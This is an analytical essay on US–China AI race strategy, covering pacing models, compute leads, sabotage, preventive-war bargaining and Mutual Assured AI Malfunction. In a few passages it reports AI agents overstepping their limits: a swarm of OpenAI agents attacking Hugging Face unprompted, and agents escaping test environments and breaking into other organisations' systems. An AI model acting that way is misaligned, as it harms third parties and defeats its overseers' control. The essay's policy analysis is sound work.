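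Secrecy makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a rival can hide a new system for six months, and racing is twice as fast as safety research, it can gain a three-month lead before anyone notices. Openness helps because firms can respond to what they see and punish cheating. Information increases danger in the 2013 model because teams choose once and cannot react, so knowing that a rival is close only pushes them to take more risks.

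### Losing, copying and sabotage

The trailing side's response depends most on how bad it is to lose. A firm that drops out of a patent race loses a profit, but a state that drops out of an AI race may fear for its security. In the lottery contest with a prize worth 100, equal rivals each spend 25, and a trailing side that gets half as much for its money spends 22. If the trailing side also has twice as much at stake as the leader, it spends 50, so fear of losing can outweigh the discouragement of being behind.

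The same holds in Roussel and colleagues' model, where *W* covers hostility between the states and the benefits that spill over to the loser. If *W* is below about 0.19, the laggard joins the leader's pause at both gaps, even if it does not fear losing control. At a *W* of 0.7 and a gap of 0.2, it joins once *C* exceeds 2.2. The leader can influence *W*. Sharing medical or economic gains from AI, for example, could make concession more likely without shrinking the lead.

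The models also differ on whether following costs less than leading. Firms in the patent-race models pay the same for each stage, but Chinese laboratories can copy much of what American ones discover. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind that advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because its progress slows as the gap closes and it has less to learn. The 12 months is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. From this, the model implies that about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader.

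On those numbers, the follower's own research moves at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed at the same capability, and a leader that kept moving faster than that would never lose its place. The margin shrinks if the follower has more computing power, and a follower with as much as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Denial lengthens the margin only modestly. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months.

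Blocking imitation may also give the follower more reason to innovate. In a model of competing firms by Billette de Villemeur and co-authors, a high enough cost of imitation makes firms race to be first, while cheap imitation can lead them to wait for someone else to innovate. By that logic, a successful American campaign against distillation could push Chinese companies to spend more on original research. In Gan's model, the follower always races at full speed, so his estimates leave out this response.

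None of these race models lets the trailing side damage the leader's programme. That omission matters in Roussel and colleagues' model. Sabotage can be added by letting the laggard wipe out the leader's advantage, with *W* still at 1, *C* at 2 and uncertainty at 0.1. Each state would then have an even chance of winning if both paused, which is worth 0.5, compared with 0.125 if both raced.

At a gap of 0.2, the laggard can get a payoff of 0.208 by racing, so sabotage is better than racing only if it leads to a mutual pause. At a gap of 0.5, racing yields only 0.016, so sabotage is better whether or not a pause follows, before counting the risk that it fails or that the leader retaliates. A larger lead discourages racing but makes sabotage more attractive, so preventing sabotage depends more on the laggard's fear of retaliation.

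## 2014–2026: The argument that a large AI lead buys time for safety

The race models take the size of the lead as given, but between 2014 and 2026 several writers argued that the United States should enlarge its lead so that it would have time to develop AI carefully. Several worked for AI companies or invested in them. Their argument changed as AI improved, and the latest version requires much less of China than earlier ones did.

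### From Bostrom to *Machines of Loving Grace*

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) explained why a lead in AI might matter more than a lead in other technologies. If machines went from human ability to far beyond it within days, a project only a few months ahead could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the change took decades, several projects would go through it together and none would dominate. Bostrom also warned that projects in a close race would neglect safety. He recommended that projects collaborate, which would remove the reason for haste, rather than that one country pull ahead.

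The American government adopted the goal of a maximum lead for military and economic reasons. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now needed as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. He did not present the lead as time for safety work. The government imposed its main chip controls three weeks later.

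Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined the two concerns in his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expected rival states to race through an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, and wanted democracies to have enough of a lead that they would not have to abandon caution. To end the race, he proposed that the United States, once it was clearly going to win, offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on the spread of the technology. He thought China would accept because it would have no better option.

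Amodei proposed a similar bargain that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would then combine military superiority with offers to share the benefits of AI, until even its strongest opponents found it better to stop competing. Corr supported the plan in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* and wanted the G7 and NATO to set up a joint AI task force within months. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei accepted that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down alone. He said America had to stay ahead because China would use powerful AI badly and because a close contest would turn into a race.

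### The versions of 2026

In May 2026, Anthropic proposed an American lead of 12 to 24 months over China in AI. China would then not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI. Anthropic also expected the lead to reinforce itself, because each country that sided with the United States would enlarge the market for American AI and the coalition that sets the rules for AI.

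In September, Amodei proposed using the breathing room to slow development. He wrote in his essay on pacing that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own improvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to.

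His plan begins with outside evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

This version of the argument does not need China to concede anything, because the leader can use up its lead by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares it to the outcome in Roussel and colleagues' model in which only the leader pauses. The writer objects that in the model a greater fear of catastrophe makes the laggard stop, while Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The objection is fair if the aim is a mutual pause, but holding back the laggard's chips can help if the aim is only a safety margin.

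At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit recursive self-improvement and the general pace of development. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Who gains from the argument

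Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that it saw a potential market of more than $30 trillion. It completed the sale on 19 November and raised about $81 billion. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules only wealthy laboratories can afford to follow would protect the laboratories already in the lead.

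Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI at about the time he published his essays. On the other side of the debate, Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang argued that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance, and Nvidia earns money by selling chips. Such interests do not refute an argument about compute, which outsiders can check. They matter more when a company promises to give up part of its lead, because nobody can check in advance whether it will keep the promise.

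### The premises

Put together, these writings rest on four claims, though not every version needs all of them.

| Premise | Versions that need it | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The United States can win a large lead and keep it | All | Slowing down hands first place to China |
| Rivals will regard the lead as final | Aschenbrenner and Amodei in 2024 | They keep racing, and the leader can slow down only by the length of its lead |
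| Rivals will then concede or negotiate | Aschenbrenner and Amodei in 2024, and Anthropic's hope of leverage in May 2026 | They may turn to sabotage or war |
| The leader will spend its margin on safety | All that promise a safety benefit | The lead only produces more powerful AI sooner |

The essay *counter considerations on ai arms races* identifies a further assumption, that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. If it could not, a rival would have little reason to regard any lead as final.

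### Whether the United States can win and keep the lead

Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, makes the most detailed case that the United States can slow down without losing. In his version of pacing, companies limit the compute they devote to research but continue to use AI. He thinks the United States can do this because it is several years ahead in compute.

He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times faster when their models are equally capable. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because some experiments depend on the results of others and cannot run at the same time. His two figures fit a rule in which research speed rises with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87. The table applies that rule to an American laboratory that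 restricts the compute it uses for research.

| Share of its research compute that the American laboratory uses | Compute compared with the Chinese laboratory | Research speed compared with the Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 29% | Equal | Equal |
| 10% | 0.35 times | 0.6 times |

A laboratory could use 43 per cent of its research compute for safety and security and still increase its lead with the other 57 per cent. Deployment strengthens Parrack's case. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China used half its compute for research and one American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI, 17 times China's 0.5. If three American laboratories each matched China's research compute, the United States would still have 15 times as much left as China.

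Other estimates of the national ratio are similar. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at about 10 to 1, and Anthropic cites a study that projects 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its controls. Estimates for individual laboratories differ much more. ChinaTalk's ratio of 16 to 1 would make American research four times as fast by the same rule, about twice the advantage Parrack calculates.

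Parrack considers three objections to his argument, one of which is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If the Chinese laboratory in his comparison had a quarter of China's compute, an American laboratory with 3.5 times as much would still have only seven-eighths of China's total. A pooled Chinese project would then be slightly faster than any single American laboratory. The United States could pool its compute too, but antitrust law makes that difficult, and Amodei concedes that companies would need government help to coordinate.

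Another objection is that export controls might fail after the United States has slowed down. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how the ratio of American to Chinese compute would change under two policies.

| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking disappoints | Ratio in 2030 if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud firms | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
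| Enforce strict limits on rental, smuggling and chip sales | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

By 2030, strict controls with successful Chinese chipmaking give the same compute ratio as loose controls with disappointing Chinese chipmaking. The lead therefore depends as much on China's industry as on American policy. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, which the group considers the crucial years. The compute lead looks secure if those are the crucial years, but much less so if they come after 2030.

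Parrack's remaining objection is that the United States might accidentally let China pull ahead. By his figures, an American laboratory three months behind but moving 1.9 times as fast would catch up in about 3.3 months. That assumes the laboratory would still be faster after falling behind. If the better model greatly speeds up research, the side that gets it first might keep its lead even with less compute.

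Parrack warns that China could also gain much of the American advantage overnight by copying models or stealing their weights (the files that contain a trained model). He cites a 2024 study by RAND, a policy research organisation, which found that the leading laboratories were not on course to withstand theft by a state. Slower development would give them time to improve their security, so it might protect the lead as well as use it up.

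The American lead is still too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. In November he said that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese laboratories kept up their pace, the United States could gain at most a year before losing first place.

### Whether rivals would see the lead as final

Rhodium describes the main disagreement as whether "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, would give the front-runner a decisive lead or take effect gradually. Chinese leaders would regard the race as lost only if they believed the lead would be decisive. Anthropic's May paper does not encourage that belief, because it rejects the idea of a finish line and expects a continuing competition for advantage, in which a country that is behind always has a reason to carry on.

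A rival that believed the race was lost might still refuse the terms it was offered. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore wants Washington to be ready to threaten China's trade to get a deal that binds both sides. If he is right, a lead in AI is not enough leverage by itself, and the United States would have to offer China something closer to equality.

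*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the September essay within two days, in the first official response to it. The essay had also asked for tighter chip controls, so the response does not show whether Beijing objected to pacing or to the controls.

### What American companies did with their lead

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. In the earlier version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. The news outlet Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

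The change made the company's caution depend on being ahead, in line with the commanding-lead argument. But Anthropic's nearest competitors are American, and Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months apart. A lead over China would not by itself meet the condition, because a company a year ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of OpenAI or Google.

Anthropic did give up some advantage in the following months. In April it gave only selected partners access to a model called Mythos Preview because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Amodei later claimed that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back the Mythos models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account hostile to Amodei, notes that Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone on 9 June, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview.

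OpenAI also stopped work more than once and cancelled a release in response to its agents escaping their test environments and breaking into other organisations' systems. This is evidence that a company will stop when its own products cause trouble, which is a weaker claim than that a company will slow down because it has a large lead.

AI companies kept releasing models after Amodei's September essay. Anthropic launched one ten days later, and OpenAI launched one within minutes of Anthropic's. On 9 November Anthropic released its most powerful models so far, but limited one to approved organisations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne Penn, one of its product managers. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November.

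On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment and would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic took other steps as well:

- It stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.
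- It barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping to build later models for 14 days, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment and security, and said that more than 100 others would follow.

The six-week delay uses a meaningful part of a lead of 6 to 12 months, between 12 and 23 per cent, but it is only 6 to 12 per cent of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Part of the delay also protects the lead, because better security makes the model harder to steal. Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus in October that it was postponing training by more than a month to guard against theft. One critic accused the company of presenting a missed deadline as restraint, which outsiders cannot easily check. Amodei's decision in January on whether to extend the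 delay will be better evidence.

After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the increase to AI doing AI research. At that rate, Anthropic would have to stop improving its models for half of every year to bring its average pace back to the earlier level.

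Outside checks on this remain limited. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praises Anthropic and OpenAI for admitting embedded evaluators but says neither has given them the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. Without that access, the public has to rely on a company's own account of how much of its lead it is using for safety.

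Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. Share prices can move for many reasons on a single day, but investors evidently did not see the announcement as a serious loss. This suggests that a six-week delay did Anthropic little harm, but it does not show how the company would behave if slowing down meant losing customers.

### What the government did

President Donald Trump refused to slow down AI. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he said "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States must keep its advantage over China. For him the lead is the aim itself, and he has no reason to give any of it up for safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Amodei had no business running Anthropic if he truly thought AI could end humanity.

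The administration did accept some voluntary measures. It backed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, and it agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither limits the speed of development.

In November the Commerce Department did more to protect the lead by issuing a rule against Chinese AI developers renting American compute in overseas data centres. The rule closed a gap in the earlier controls. Rhodium calls it the department's biggest move on technology controls in Trump's second term, but doubts that the administration will fully commit to either strict or loose controls, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree.

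The government's refusal matters because no company can use the national lead on its own. If Anthropic slows down, its customers can go to OpenAI or Google, however far China trails all three. Amodei recognises this, so he asks Congress for rules that would bind every American laboratory. In 2026 the United States led China, but no authority was both able and willing to use that lead for safety.

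### How large a lead is enough

Qian got no clear answer in Washington about how large a lead would be enough, and she argues that people would be unwilling to say however large the gap was. Benchmarks had shown China behind throughout the previous year, yet Americans still described it as catching up. She attributes this to anxiety, which people support by picking out fields where China looks strong.

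She thinks several of those fields matter little to frontier AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and extra power is of little use without advanced chips. Prominent researchers have moved back to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at American institutions in 2025. If people fear China because of such evidence, a larger lead in models will not remove that fear.

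One reply is that the current lead is already large enough to allow for caution. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and thinks it could be more cautious than Amodei believes. ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion because Chinese laboratories learn so much from American ones. If American companies tested their models for six more months before release, Chinese companies would also wait longer for something to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

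These replies answer the worry that pacing would hand first place to China, but they leave open when a government should start pacing. Parrack comes closest, suggesting that the United States might use twice as much compute for research as China does and devote the rest to safety and security. Such a rule includes a limit, and officials can estimate chip counts more easily than they can agree on how many months ahead a model is. But it would work only if the people setting it accepted the compute ratio as the measure of the race, and by Qian's account, many of them would point to China's factories or power stations instead.

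## 2025–2026: The argument that a large AI lead invites sabotage or war

If Americans cannot say how large an AI lead would be enough, Chinese leaders have no way to know where it will stop. Several writers argue that a trailing state in that position might sabotage the leader's AI programme, or go to war, before the lead becomes decisive. The worry in AI is mostly that the state behind will strike because it expects to fall further back, whereas during the atomic monopoly Americans debated preventive war because they were ahead and expected rivals to catch up.

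### Why a promise of restraint may not be enough

War is puzzling if governments are rational, because it destroys things that the two sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states might still fight, one of which is that each side knows things about its strength that it cannot safely reveal. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians without giving away how it planned to win. Similarly, if an AI leader's models had found a way into a rival's military networks, it could not prove this without showing the rival what to repair.

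Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem. Nobody can enforce bargains between states, so a state may reject a deal it would otherwise accept because it expects the other side to break it. This can lead to war even when both sides fully know each other's strength and aims. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. A state that is about to become much stronger has to promise its rival enough to keep it from fighting now, but the rival can foresee that the state will want to break the promise once it is stronger.

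Suppose that two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. If they go to war, the winner takes the whole prize from then on, and each side loses 0.1 once. The trailing state has a 0.4 chance of winning a war in the first period, but only a 0.1 chance from the second period on, when the leader makes a breakthrough.

Over ten periods, fighting now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 = 3.9 to the trailing state. If it waits, the leader can give it at most the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. After that, the leader needs to offer only what the trailing state could get by fighting later, which is 0.1 × 9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.8 to the trailing state.

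| Number of periods | Value of fighting now | Most the trailing state can get from peace | Can a bargain hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Just |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | No |
| 10 | 3.9 | 1.8 | No |

Both states would do better under a deal that gave the trailing state 40 per cent of the prize in all ten periods. The trailing state would get 4.0 and the leader 6.0, each 0.1 more than after a war. But after the breakthrough the leader could cut the trailing state's share, and the trailing state would be too weak to stop it.

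Even a less dramatic breakthrough can rule out a peaceful bargain. Over ten periods, no bargain holds if the trailing state's chance of winning suddenly drops from 0.4 to below a third. If the chance instead fell by a thirtieth in each period, reaching 0.1 in the tenth, the leader could keep the peace by giving up 0.7 of the prize in the first period and less in each later one. A lead that widens gradually leaves time for such concessions, but an intelligence explosion might not. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the commitment problem therefore creates a significant risk of war before any state reaches superintelligence.

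Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this account does not explain how fighting solves the problem, since the stronger state is no easier to trust after a battle than before it. The example avoids this objection by assuming that one war settles everything. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because a country can rebuild a data centre and its researchers keep their knowledge, so a trailing state might have to attack repeatedly.

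### How racing could defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) turned similar reasoning against the case for a decisive American lead. For the sake of argument, they accept two of its assumptions, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If so, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, and might expect the fighting to stay limited because Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear war.

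Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. The rival may not understand what superintelligence would mean, the leader may keep its project secret, or the rival may think it can win the race itself. They consider secrecy nearly impossible for a project of the necessary size. The third exception disappears as the lead grows. A longer lead then gives the trailing state more reason to interfere, as it did in Roussel and colleagues' model once sabotage was added.

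They also think winning would endanger the winner. It might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat a superpower, or the few people in charge of the system might use it to end democracy at home. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, with the same preferences as the benign states in Kydd's game.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. They count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing, and think it is especially plausible if the leader will not or cannot commit not to use AGI for domination. This is Fearon's commitment problem.

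These arguments are strongest against the belief that AI will bring total dominance. They are weaker against Trump, or against Anthropic's view that the competition has no finish line. If AI spreads through an economy gradually, as electricity did, rivals have time to adapt and much less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say that the United States could keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

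### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expected rivals to sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. They called this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

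The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" argued that relations between the AI powers were already described by Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. It argued that MAIM could keep the peace because no state would expect such a bid to succeed. To make MAIM more stable, it recommended that governments make clear how they would escalate and build data centres away from cities.

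A trailing state would lose less by attempting sabotage than by going to war. Suppose the trailing state in the earlier example receives 0.4 of the prize in each period before the breakthrough and 0.1 afterwards. Delaying the breakthrough by one period is then worth 0.3. If an attempt at sabotage uses up 0.1, it is worth making when its chance of success is above one in three. But if each attempt carries a one-in-ten chance of starting a war in which the state would lose 5, the expected loss from war is 0.5, so even sabotage that always works is a bad choice. MAIM therefore works only if the leader fears sabotage more than the saboteur fears retaliation.

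If MAIM works, the United States could not gain a decisive lead unless its rivals allowed it. It might still have to slow down, but out of fear of attack rather than because it had time to spare. Amodei wants laboratories to protect their models from theft, which would also make sabotage harder. If Beijing relied on sabotage to keep the balance, it could see these measures as preparation for a bid for dominance.

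### Whether a state could carry out the sabotage

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, collects papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one of them, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller lists more potential targets than any government could protect, including chip factories, power lines, data centres and the models themselves, as well as researchers and investors, whom an attacker could threaten or kill.

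But the more damage an attack does, the harder it is to hide. Mueller thinks crippling the American AI industry by physical force would take more than a few small strikes, and the American nuclear arsenal should do much to discourage anything larger. Small or subtle attacks are easier to deny, so threats of retaliation are less likely to prevent them. But such attacks are also less likely to stop a breakthrough, especially when several companies are pursuing it.

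A saboteur would also have to know when to act, but outsiders cannot see what a model has learned. MAIM's threshold is a rival's bid for dominance, and there is no clear line between that and ordinary research. Companies already use their models to speed up research, and they do so a little more each month. A state may act too late if it waits for proof, but acting early may start a crisis over ordinary progress, such as a better programming assistant. Explicit red lines would help, but Mueller points out that a rival could also use them to judge how far it can safely go.

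Others have questioned whether MAIM can deter anyone. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence, described how MAIM would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that mutual sabotage of AI would probably not work.

Accidents could also be mistaken for sabotage. If a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese laboratory, officials who expected American sabotage would find it hard to believe that the agents had acted on their own.

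Beijing might not want to sabotage American AI. Mueller suggests that China may be content to follow closely, because it expects to apply the technology better than the country that invents it. It may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. If China is learning from American models, sabotaging the laboratories that build them would damage its own supply of ideas. It would want to spy on them instead, but an American security officer who found a Chinese intruder could not easily tell whether the aim was to copy a model or corrupt it.

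### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Thirty years after his article on the causes of war, Fearon argues in a chapter for the same volume that even superintelligence is unlikely to let one nuclear power safely invade another. To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse at full scale.

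The defender could make this harder without advanced AI of its own. It could use decoys, move its launchers at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. If the attacker built a nearly perfect missile defence, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion even though it has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the American population.

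If he is right, the leader's breakthrough would reduce the trailing state's security much less than in the ten-period example, and war would cost far more than 0.1. If war cost the trailing state 5, fighting now would be worth 0.4 × 10 − 5, or −1, which is worse than a peace that gave it nothing. Under peace it could expect to keep much of what it has, because the leader could not take its territory without risking its own cities.

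Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers, and suggest that espionage could soon wipe out its advantage. Without such dominance, they say, losing the race is much less frightening because the losers can catch up later.

Some historical cases support Fearon's argument. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges before its discovery in 2010. Neither Iraq nor Iran had a nuclear weapon. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China had only a small arsenal, but the Soviet Union did not attack.

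This reassurance may not hold because governments act on what they believe. Mueller argues that leaders who wrongly thought a rival was about to escape nuclear retaliation might still attack it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are more likely to doubt the threat for now, because superintelligence remains a theory and they tend to dismiss it as science fiction. The three researchers also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless.

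That could change if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and think a state might take that risk again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it. AI might make a war there more likely even if the war began for older reasons.

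Nuclear weapons could also become more dangerous as states worked to keep them credible. A weaker state that feared losing its deterrent might let a computer decide when to launch, as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly did. Fearon accepts that new weapons and procedures would bring their own risks. So a large AI lead could raise the chance of an accidental nuclear war even if no government chose to start a preventive war.

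### Whether faster progress would be safer

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND volume, disagrees that racing itself is the main danger. Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. Getting through that period quickly would leave less time for mistakes, provided governments could track each other's progress through published tests, computing power and energy use. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction, and so avoid crises that neither side wanted.

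Her argument addresses Fearon's problem of private information, but it does not solve the commitment problem, which remains even when nothing is hidden. Speed makes that problem worse because no bargain can cover a sudden shift in power. Better information can also make war more likely. Powell points to Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. If the Chinese government could measure the American lead exactly, it might be calmer about a small lead but more alarmed by a large one.

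Kreps cites 1945 to 1962 as a time when uncertainty led to repeated crises. The Cuban missile crisis does not fit her case well, because it came after satellites had revealed the Soviet shortage of missiles. Once both sides knew the true balance, Khrushchev had more reason to change it.

Transparency is also harder to get in a race. Kreps admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by disclosing its progress when its rival does not, and that a state with a temporary edge might prefer secrecy. Her proposal is most useful as advice to disclose more, however fast states move. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that fast competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security. If so, rushing to shorten the uncertain period would also make an accident during it more likely.

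### War games and the record so far

War games let researchers watch people make such choices, though the players face no real consequences. In the best-known one on AI competition, *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and AI companies as the technology advances. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described what facilitators had seen in 43 sessions over four years. Races made the simulated world less stable, and cybersecurity often decided who kept an advantage. Players frequently reached international agreements, but these then came under strain.

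These observations suggest that players competing over AI readily turn to theft and cyberattacks. But they are based on the facilitators' experience, and the sessions did not compare large and small leads under controlled conditions. A better test would give different groups the same crisis, tell some they were six months behind and others they were two years behind, and count how many chose sabotage or war.

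The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 of its own exercises to write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, China steals an American model, and Washington responds with cyberattacks on the leading Chinese laboratory. The attacks do little damage because China has isolated its main computing site. The scenario shows that informed people find sabotage by the leader plausible too, but the project chose the outcome, so it is not a result in the way a count of players' decisions would be.

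No state has been publicly shown to have sabotaged or attacked a rival's AI programme to prevent a breakthrough. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, discuss preventive war over AI as a possibility but name no case of it. The absence of known cases is weak evidence against covert sabotage, because a corrupted training run can look like an ordinary engineering failure. It is stronger evidence against open attacks, which nobody could hide. The record also covers only a period in which the American lead in models was about half a year, so it cannot show how China would react to the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants.

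## 2022–2025: How China responded to the American AI lead

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machinery for making them. Less than eight weeks later the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that no Chinese company could match. The search company Baidu demonstrated its own chatbot, Ernie, in March 2023, but regulators did not let the general public use it until August. In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, still thought Chinese companies were possibly two years behind the best American ones. China therefore faced a clear American lead and a severe loss of access to chips at almost the same time. The order of later events helps show which one it was reacting to.

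### Programmes older than the lead and the controls

China's drive to make its own chips began long before ChatGPT. In 2014 the government set out to become a global leader in every major part of the chip industry by 2030, and created a national investment fund, the Big Fund, which helped to build up SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Asia Society's *China's Big Fund 3.0* describes the fund as a more market-driven form of support that also drew in private investors. In 2015 an industrial plan called Made in China 2025 set a goal of supplying 70 per cent of core components and materials domestically within ten years. The national AI plan, which aimed for world leadership by 2030, followed in 2017.

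American controls cannot explain these programmes, though a foreign lead may have influenced the AI plan. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of Go, a game that began in China. Beijing published its plan sixteen months later but did not spend heavily on it at first. *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate that ChinaTalk published in April 2025, puts spending on the plan's main research programme at only $300 million, spread over dozens of small projects.

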